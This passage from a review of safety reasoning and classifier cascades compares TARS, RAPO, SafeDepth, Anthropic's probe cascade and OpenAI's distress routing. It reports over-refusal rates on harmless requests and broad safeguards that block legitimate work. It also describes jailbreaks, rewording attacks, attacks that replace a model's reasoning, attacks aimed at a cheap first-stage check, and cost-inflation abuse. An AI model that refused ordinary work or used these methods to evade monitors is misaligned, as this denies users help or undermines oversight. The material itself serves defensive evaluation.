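Here $m$ is the highest harm score that a moderation service gives the answer, $h$ is a helpfulness score between 0 and 1, and $f$ is 1 if the model marks off its reasoning properly and 0 if it doesn't. The reward has no term for length, so the model had to learn by itself when longer reasoning helped.

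Kim and colleagues checked whether it had, using a benchmark of harmful prompts sorted by topic.

| Topic | Reasoning tokens | Answer tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 290 | 165 |
| Help with crimes | 306 | 249 |
| Potentially inappropriate topics | 372 | 316 |
| Advice that needs an expert | 457 | 609 |

The most ambiguous topic got nearly 60% more reasoning than the clearest, which at 50 tokens a second means about nine seconds instead of six. But answer length increased much more than reasoning length, so some of the extra reasoning may have gone into planning a long answer rather than deciding whether to give one.

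Requests for help with crimes got little reasoning, which is consistent with the allocation formula when the requests are blunt. Disguised requests are harder to handle because the model has to detect signs of the disguise before it can give them more reasoning.

When another model repeatedly reworded harmful requests, the TARS model gave safe answers about 94% of the time, compared with about 73% for a version that had only imitated R1's reasoning. Reasoning was not the only factor. Across all the attacks, a version trained by reinforcement learning without reasoning balanced safety and helpfulness better than the imitator, and TARS beat both. The TARS model's internal state also separated attacks from ambiguous harmless requests more widely before it had written any reasoning, which fits Ri and colleagues' finding that the outcome is largely predictable before the reasoning begins. To find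 out how much adapting the length of reasoning to each query contributes, one would have to fix it at about 350 tokens for every query and see whether the model did worse.

### Rewarding the right amount of safety reasoning

Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RAPO*, included the amount of reasoning in the reward. They had noticed that Qwen3-1.7B reasoned longer about elaborate attacks, but mostly not about safety. Its reasoning grew from 371 tokens on the plainest harmful prompts to 1,096 on the most complex. The share about safety fell from 55% to 25% when the model refused, and from 27% to 6% when the attack worked. Attacks succeeded 9% of the time on the plainest prompts and 58% on the most complex.

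They explain this with a simple mathematical model, in which a request is an average of one harmful idea $c_0$ and $k$ innocent ones wrapped around it:

$$x_0 = \frac{1}{k+1}\,(c_0 + c_1 + \cdots + c_k)$$

As $k$ grows, the harmful idea makes up a smaller fraction of the request. Wei and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the number of reasoning steps about safety must grow at least in proportion to $k$ for the model to refuse. The measurements are weaker support than they look, because a model that is about to refuse will write about safety whether or not that text influences the decision.

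RAPO first teaches the model to begin its reasoning with a paragraph on safety. During reinforcement learning, a judge rates how complex the request is and whether the amount of safety analysis suits that complexity. The reward is 1 if it does, 0 if there is too little or too much analysis, and −1 if the paragraph has no safety content. Overthinking therefore never receives a negative reward. A second reward is 1 if the final answer refuses a harmful request or helps with a harmless one, and −1 otherwise.

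Despite its name, Risk-Aware Preference Optimization uses a judge that rates complexity rather than how much harm a mistake would do. The judge gives a plain question about making a bomb the lowest rating and a harmless but intricate coding task a high one.

The table gives results for Qwen3-8B on jailbreaks from the WildJailbreak collection and on the harmless requests in XSTest. The two sets of prompts don't match, so $d'$ is useful only for comparing the rows.

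| Version of Qwen3-8B | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless requests refused | $d'$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 62.3% | 0.8% | 2.1 |
| Trained with TARS | 35.3% | 8.0% | 1.8 |
| Trained with RAPO | 7.4% | 9.6% | 2.8 |

RAPO made the model refuse more and also improved its judgment, but the model refused nearly one in ten harmless requests. In this test, TARS seems to have changed only the model's threshold for refusing. This result may understate TARS, because Wei and colleagues retrained it on their own data, and researchers seldom tune a rival method as carefully as their own.

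Rewarding the model for matching its reasoning to the request protected against attacks less than the ordinary reward for a good final answer. On Qwen3-1.7B, attacks succeeded 34.4% of the time with the reasoning reward alone, 22.3% with the final-answer reward alone and 15.8% with both. The model learned to refuse attacks much better than it learned to adjust its reasoning to them. At the end of training, the judge still rated the safety paragraph too shallow on 76% of prompts.

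### What efficiency training leaves out

Most training methods that ration a model's reasoning give rewards only for correct, short answers. In the maths training by Kassenaar and colleagues, a correct answer in the quickest mode starts at 1.3 points and loses about 3% of its value for every 200 tokens. If a model trained this way on ordinary requests spent 200 tokens checking each one for signs of harm, and the check prevented a mistake once in 1,000 requests, the extra tokens would lower the reward by about 3% while the prevented mistakes would raise it by only 0.1%. Training would therefore tend to remove the check unless the mistakes it prevented counted about 30 times as much as a wrong sum, and in training on maths problems alone it would prevent no mistakes.

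*SafeDepth* (Li and Harris, 2026) tested two systems that adjust how much they reason, and compared each with the model it was built on. ARM, which chooses between direct answers and longer formats, gave harmful responses to 89.8% of a set of harmful requests, compared with 38.7% for its original model. For Plan-and-Budget, the rate rose from 1.6% to 21.3%. Reduced reasoning may not be the whole cause of ARM's increase, because ARM had also gone through further training, which can weaken refusals even when reasoning length stays the same. ARM also refused fewer harmless requests, so part of the change was a greater willingness to answer requests in general.

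### Choosing layers token by token

Li and Harris mainly studied models that save computation by letting each token skip some layers. Azizi and colleagues had found that removing two layers from an ordinary Qwen model hurt its maths more than its refusals. Safety suffered much more in FlexiDepth, a layer-skipping version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which gave unsafe responses to 41.7% of harmful WildJailbreak requests, compared with 8.3% for the full model.

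The skipped layers mattered most while the model was reading the request. Restoring them only during reading cut unsafe responses to 9.6%, while restoring them only during writing left the rate at 36.4%. Extra layers also add the least delay during reading. But restoring them only during reading raised refusals of harmless XSTest requests from 12.0% to 27.6%.

More computation didn't always help. In a smaller test, restoring layer 18 during reading cut unsafe responses from 50.0% to 21.9%, and restoring layer 32 changed nothing. Li and Harris therefore built SafeDepth to learn *which* layers each token needs. At each layer, a small router scores two options, running the layer or skipping it:

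$$s_{t,\ell} = W_2\,\sigma\bigl(W_1\,\mathrm{LN}(h_{t,\ell}) + e_\ell + e_\phi\bigr) + b$$

Here $h_{t,\ell}$ is the model's internal state for token $t$ at layer $\ell$, and LN rescales it. The term $e_\ell$ identifies the layer, and $e_\phi$ indicates whether the model is reading or writing. Training sets $W_1$, $W_2$, $b$ and both $e$ terms, and $\sigma$ is a fixed nonlinear function. The router picks the option with the higher score. If it skips the layer, a small adapter estimates the layer's output. The model still computes the information that later tokens need to refer back to this one, because without it, accuracy on grade-school maths fell from 66.6% to 0.8%.

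After preparing the adapters, Li and Harris trained the system in two stages, leaving Llama's own weights unchanged. In the first stage, efficiency training, the router and adapters learned to predict text well, stay close to the full model and run few layers. After this stage, the system gave unsafe responses to 46.8% of harmful requests.

The second stage starts from unsafe responses. The training procedure reverses the router's decision at one layer for every token in the prompt, and the model answers again. If the new answer is safe, the procedure tests single tokens at that layer to find which decisions mattered. When no single change is enough, it tries combinations. The router learns to favour the changes that worked, which sometimes means skipping a layer that used to run. Harmless requests serve as a control, so that the router keeps the paths that already give useful answers.

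The table compares SafeDepth with the full model and two other layer-skipping systems. The last column is the computation per response to a harmful WildJailbreak request, in trillions of operations.

| Model | Unsafe, WildJailbreak | Harmless refused, WildJailbreak | Unsafe, human-written jailbreaks | Harmless refused, XSTest | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full Llama-3-8B | 8.3% | 21.9% | 9.0% | 4.4% | 3.97 |
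| FlexiDepth | 41.7% | 5.5% | 55.4% | 12.0% | 7.07 |
| DiffSkip | 31.3% | 7.8% | 45.6% | 12.0% | 14.05 |
| SafeDepth | 30.2% | 8.6% | 25.3% | 4.0% | 5.34 |

On WildJailbreak, SafeDepth's advantage over FlexiDepth comes mostly from a greater tendency to refuse. If every safe response to a harmful request counts as a refusal, $d'$ is 1.8 for FlexiDepth, 1.9 for SafeDepth and 2.2 for the full model. The other two tests show a real improvement in judgment, with a combined $d'$ of 1.0 for FlexiDepth, 2.4 for SafeDepth and 3.0 for the full model.

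Li and Harris also tested ShortGPT and LaCo, which permanently cut Llama from 32 layers to 24. Both pruned models got stuck repeating text in more than 88% of their responses to harmful requests, so they used over three times as much computation as the full model.

SafeDepth repairs some of the damage that layer skipping does, but on harmful WildJailbreak requests it is still much less safe than the original model, which runs every layer. The original model also uses about a quarter less computation on these requests because it usually refuses briefly, averaging 123 tokens per response compared with SafeDepth's 252. On maths, SafeDepth saves 30% of the computation, so an operator with mostly ordinary traffic would save money overall, but accuracy falls from 70.4% to 66.6%.

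### A cheap check on everything

Anthropic uses a cascade, in which a check that needs little compute covers all traffic and one that needs more covers only what looks suspicious. Its first system, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), instead used one classifier to check every request and another to check every answer as the model wrote it. Anthropic trained both on artificial examples generated from a written list of what is harmful and what is allowed. The system added 23% to computing costs and refused 0.38% of real traffic, which made it hard to deploy widely.

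In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe that system's successors, which cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An answer can look harmless without the question, so they replaced the two classifiers with one that reads both together. This was more robust but used 50% more compute. They then put a smaller classifier in front of it, and finally replaced that smaller one with a probe that reads the main model's internal state.

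If the costly check has a cost of 1 per exchange, the cheap check costs $c$ and a share $f$ of traffic goes on to the second stage, the average cost is

$$c + f$$

The small classifier used about a third as much compute as the large one and passed on about 10% of traffic, so the two stages together used 0.43 times the compute of running the large classifier on all traffic. The first stage accounted for more than three quarters of that. The probe uses almost no compute and passes on 5.5% of traffic, which lowers the total to 0.055, about an eighth as much. In an example from Cunningham and colleagues, a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, while even a small separate model needs about 8 billion.

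A probe that runs on every token has many chances to raise a false alarm. Cunningham and colleagues therefore average its scores over neighbouring tokens, so that one odd word can't block an answer. They also train it to concentrate on the passages where it is most confident of harm, since the opening of a harmful exchange is often innocent. When the probe's score passes a threshold, the larger classifier reads the exchange, and the system combines their scores:

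$$z = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

Combining the probe with a separate classifier helps because the two tend to make different mistakes. On past attacks, their scores agreed less than the scores of two separate classifiers did.

Paid testers tried to get each system to give detailed answers to a set of dangerous questions. The table counts serious breaches, meaning attacks that got substantial answers to more than five questions. Costs are relative to Anthropic's rebuilt version of its first design.

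| System | Computing cost | Breaches | Attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks on request and answer | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| One check on the whole exchange | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then large | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The final system uses about a fortieth of the compute needed to check every exchange with the large classifier. Anthropic measured its refusal rate by running it alongside Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025. It would send about 5.5% of requests to the second stage and block 0.05%. The cascade accounts for little of the drop from the original 0.38%, because the rebuilt first design already refused only 0.073%.

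The final system also had the lowest breach rate, but it had only one breach, which is too few to rank it against the others. Over 198,000 attempts, the rebuilt first design's rate would have produced about four breaches, and the small-then-large cascade's rate about two. It is safer to conclude that the probe let the system check queries with far less compute and no obvious loss of robustness. Nobody in this test found a method that worked on all the questions, though experts outside the paid programme had found such methods against the earlier cascade, using automated tools and considerable effort.

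The second stage is a larger classifier, not a model that reasons at length. So this is good evidence for using more computation only on flagged queries, but it doesn't show that written deliberation on the flagged 5.5% would be worth the added time and computation.

### Sending distressed users to another model

In *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025), published on 2 September, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would soon send some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had picked. Its reasons were that reasoning models spend more time working through the context, follow safety guidelines more consistently and resist manipulation better.

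By the end of the month, OpenAI had started testing the system. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025) that ChatGPT switched models one message at a time and would name the active model if asked. He described the trigger as "sensitive and emotional topics". The Decoder noted that this was broader than the acute distress in the original announcement.

Some paying users were furious about being switched between models. TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers who accuse it of secretly switching* quotes one who complained of "silent overrides" and said that adults should choose the model that suits their risk tolerance. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *GPT model switching and lock to "restricted version of GPT‑5" without consent?*, a user asked for a way to opt out. Another reported that a question about politics in an imaginary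 company had triggered a switch and received a useless answer.

False alarms like that are hard to avoid when real cases are so rare. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. If a router caught 90% of these and wrongly flagged 1% of everything else, only about one switch in 23 would be justified. OpenAI acknowledges it has to tolerate some false positives to catch enough of the real cases.

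OpenAI sent sensitive conversations to reasoning models for about a month at most. On 3 October, according to its *Model Release Notes*, the company updated its fast model, GPT-5 Instant, and began sending these conversations there instead, so that people would get help "more quickly". It said that Instant now did "just as well" on them as the reasoning model. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* reported that OpenAI withdrew automatic switching to reasoning for free and Go users that December. By then, sensitive conversations had already been going to a fast model for two months.

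Instant seems to have improved a lot. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that Instant's share of acceptable responses rose from 27% to 93% on difficult mental-health conversations, and from 87% to 93% on conversations about intent to self-harm. OpenAI built these tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, so the older version was bound to score poorly. The addendum also compares the new Instant with the old one, not with the reasoning model that the new Instant replaced.

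In difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, clinicians found 52% fewer undesirable answers from GPT-5 than from GPT-4o, an older model that many users preferred. That is a good reason to switch someone who is in danger to GPT-5, though it doesn't help the person asking about an imaginary company.

OpenAI's release notes up to August 2026 contain no mention of returning these conversations to reasoning models. In February, the company retired GPT-4o, one of the main models users had objected to leaving, from ChatGPT. Since May, a model trained for safety reasoning has also written short notes about earlier warning signs, which ChatGPT can use in later conversations. OpenAI says it keeps these notes for a limited time and uses them only for serious safety concerns. The notes are a promising way to use deliberation selectively, because the slower model can assess warning signs before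 the user sends a message that needs a careful response.

### Attacks on the first check

In each of these systems, a quick first check determines which queries get extra effort. An attacker can therefore focus on looking harmless to that check. The obvious response is to lower its threshold for flagging queries, since a false alarm only triggers a second look. Anthropic did this, and the paid attackers tested the whole cascade, including its first stage. None of the other three approaches has been tested as thoroughly.

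The evidence for the other systems is thinner. Li and Harris tested SafeDepth with existing jailbreaks, which weren't designed to fool its router. Wei and colleagues tested RAPO against attacks that adapt to the defence, using a small Qwen model to keep rewording requests to get past it. RAPO's version of Qwen3-1.7B had blocked every request in the fixed test, but 17% to 19% of the reworded requests succeeded. A stronger attacking model would probably do better.

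When a model controls its own reasoning, attackers can also target that reasoning. Kim and colleagues tested the TARS model with an attack meant to replace its reasoning with a harmful answer, which required access to the model's internals. The attack disrupted the format, and 31% of responses never reached the marker that ends the reasoning. Of those responses, 84% were still safe, compared with 93% of the responses that included the marker.

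Routing distressed users to another model gives those who dislike being switched a reason to hide how they feel, and the users most attached to a particular model may be among those the router is meant to protect. Making the default model good enough to handle these conversations removes that incentive, and OpenAI's October update was a step toward this.

### Making the system waste effort

Somebody could also trigger the more expensive check on purpose, to run up a company's bill or slow the service for other users. In Anthropic's cascade, a request that always reaches the second stage costs about 18 times as much to check as an average one. If such requests made up 5% of traffic, the total cost of checking would nearly double. That is tolerable when checking is cheap, but it would be much worse if each flagged request triggered minutes of reasoning.

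A limit on reasoning tokens caps how much computation an attacker can waste, but attackers can also learn from it how long they must keep the model busy before it has to answer. RAPO withholds its bonus when safety reasoning is excessive, which should discourage some waste. The reported attacks on RAPO and on Anthropic's cascade tested whether harmful answers got through, not how much computation an attacker could waste, so neither defence has been shown to withstand this kind of abuse. One hint of the problem is that SafeDepth got stuck repeating itself on 5% of harmful requests, while the full model never did.

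Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that the company charges for certain requests that its safeguards block before any answer begins, in order to disrupt coordinated attacks. It limits these charges to the categories where false alarms are rarest. But the safeguards also check web pages and files that the model reads, so text that a stranger wrote can trigger a block, and the user could be charged for it.

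### Telling users about the switch

Anthropic's safeguards on Fable 5 and 5.1 also switch models, but to limit what the user can get rather than to add deliberation. They move flagged requests on subjects such as hacking and biology to a less capable Opus model. The design still addresses several of the complaints about ChatGPT. Users see a notice, the answer carries the name of the model that wrote it, and they can turn automatic switching off. Anthropic admits that the safeguards are deliberately broad and block some legitimate requests.

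With the switch off, the conversation pauses and the user can edit the message or send it to another model, so the protection remains. An off switch for distress routing would be riskier, because the original model would keep answering. OpenAI could show a notice without offering an opt-out, but telling someone in crisis that a safety system has flagged them might upset them further. In describing their systems, neither company reports testing whether notices reduce resentment or change what people disclose.

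A company can also change how much a model deliberates without switching models. In January 2026, OpenAI shortened the standard and light thinking times for GPT-5.2 Thinking because users preferred faster responses. It also accidentally shortened the extended setting, which people choose when they want more careful answers, and restored it on 4 February, more than three weeks later.
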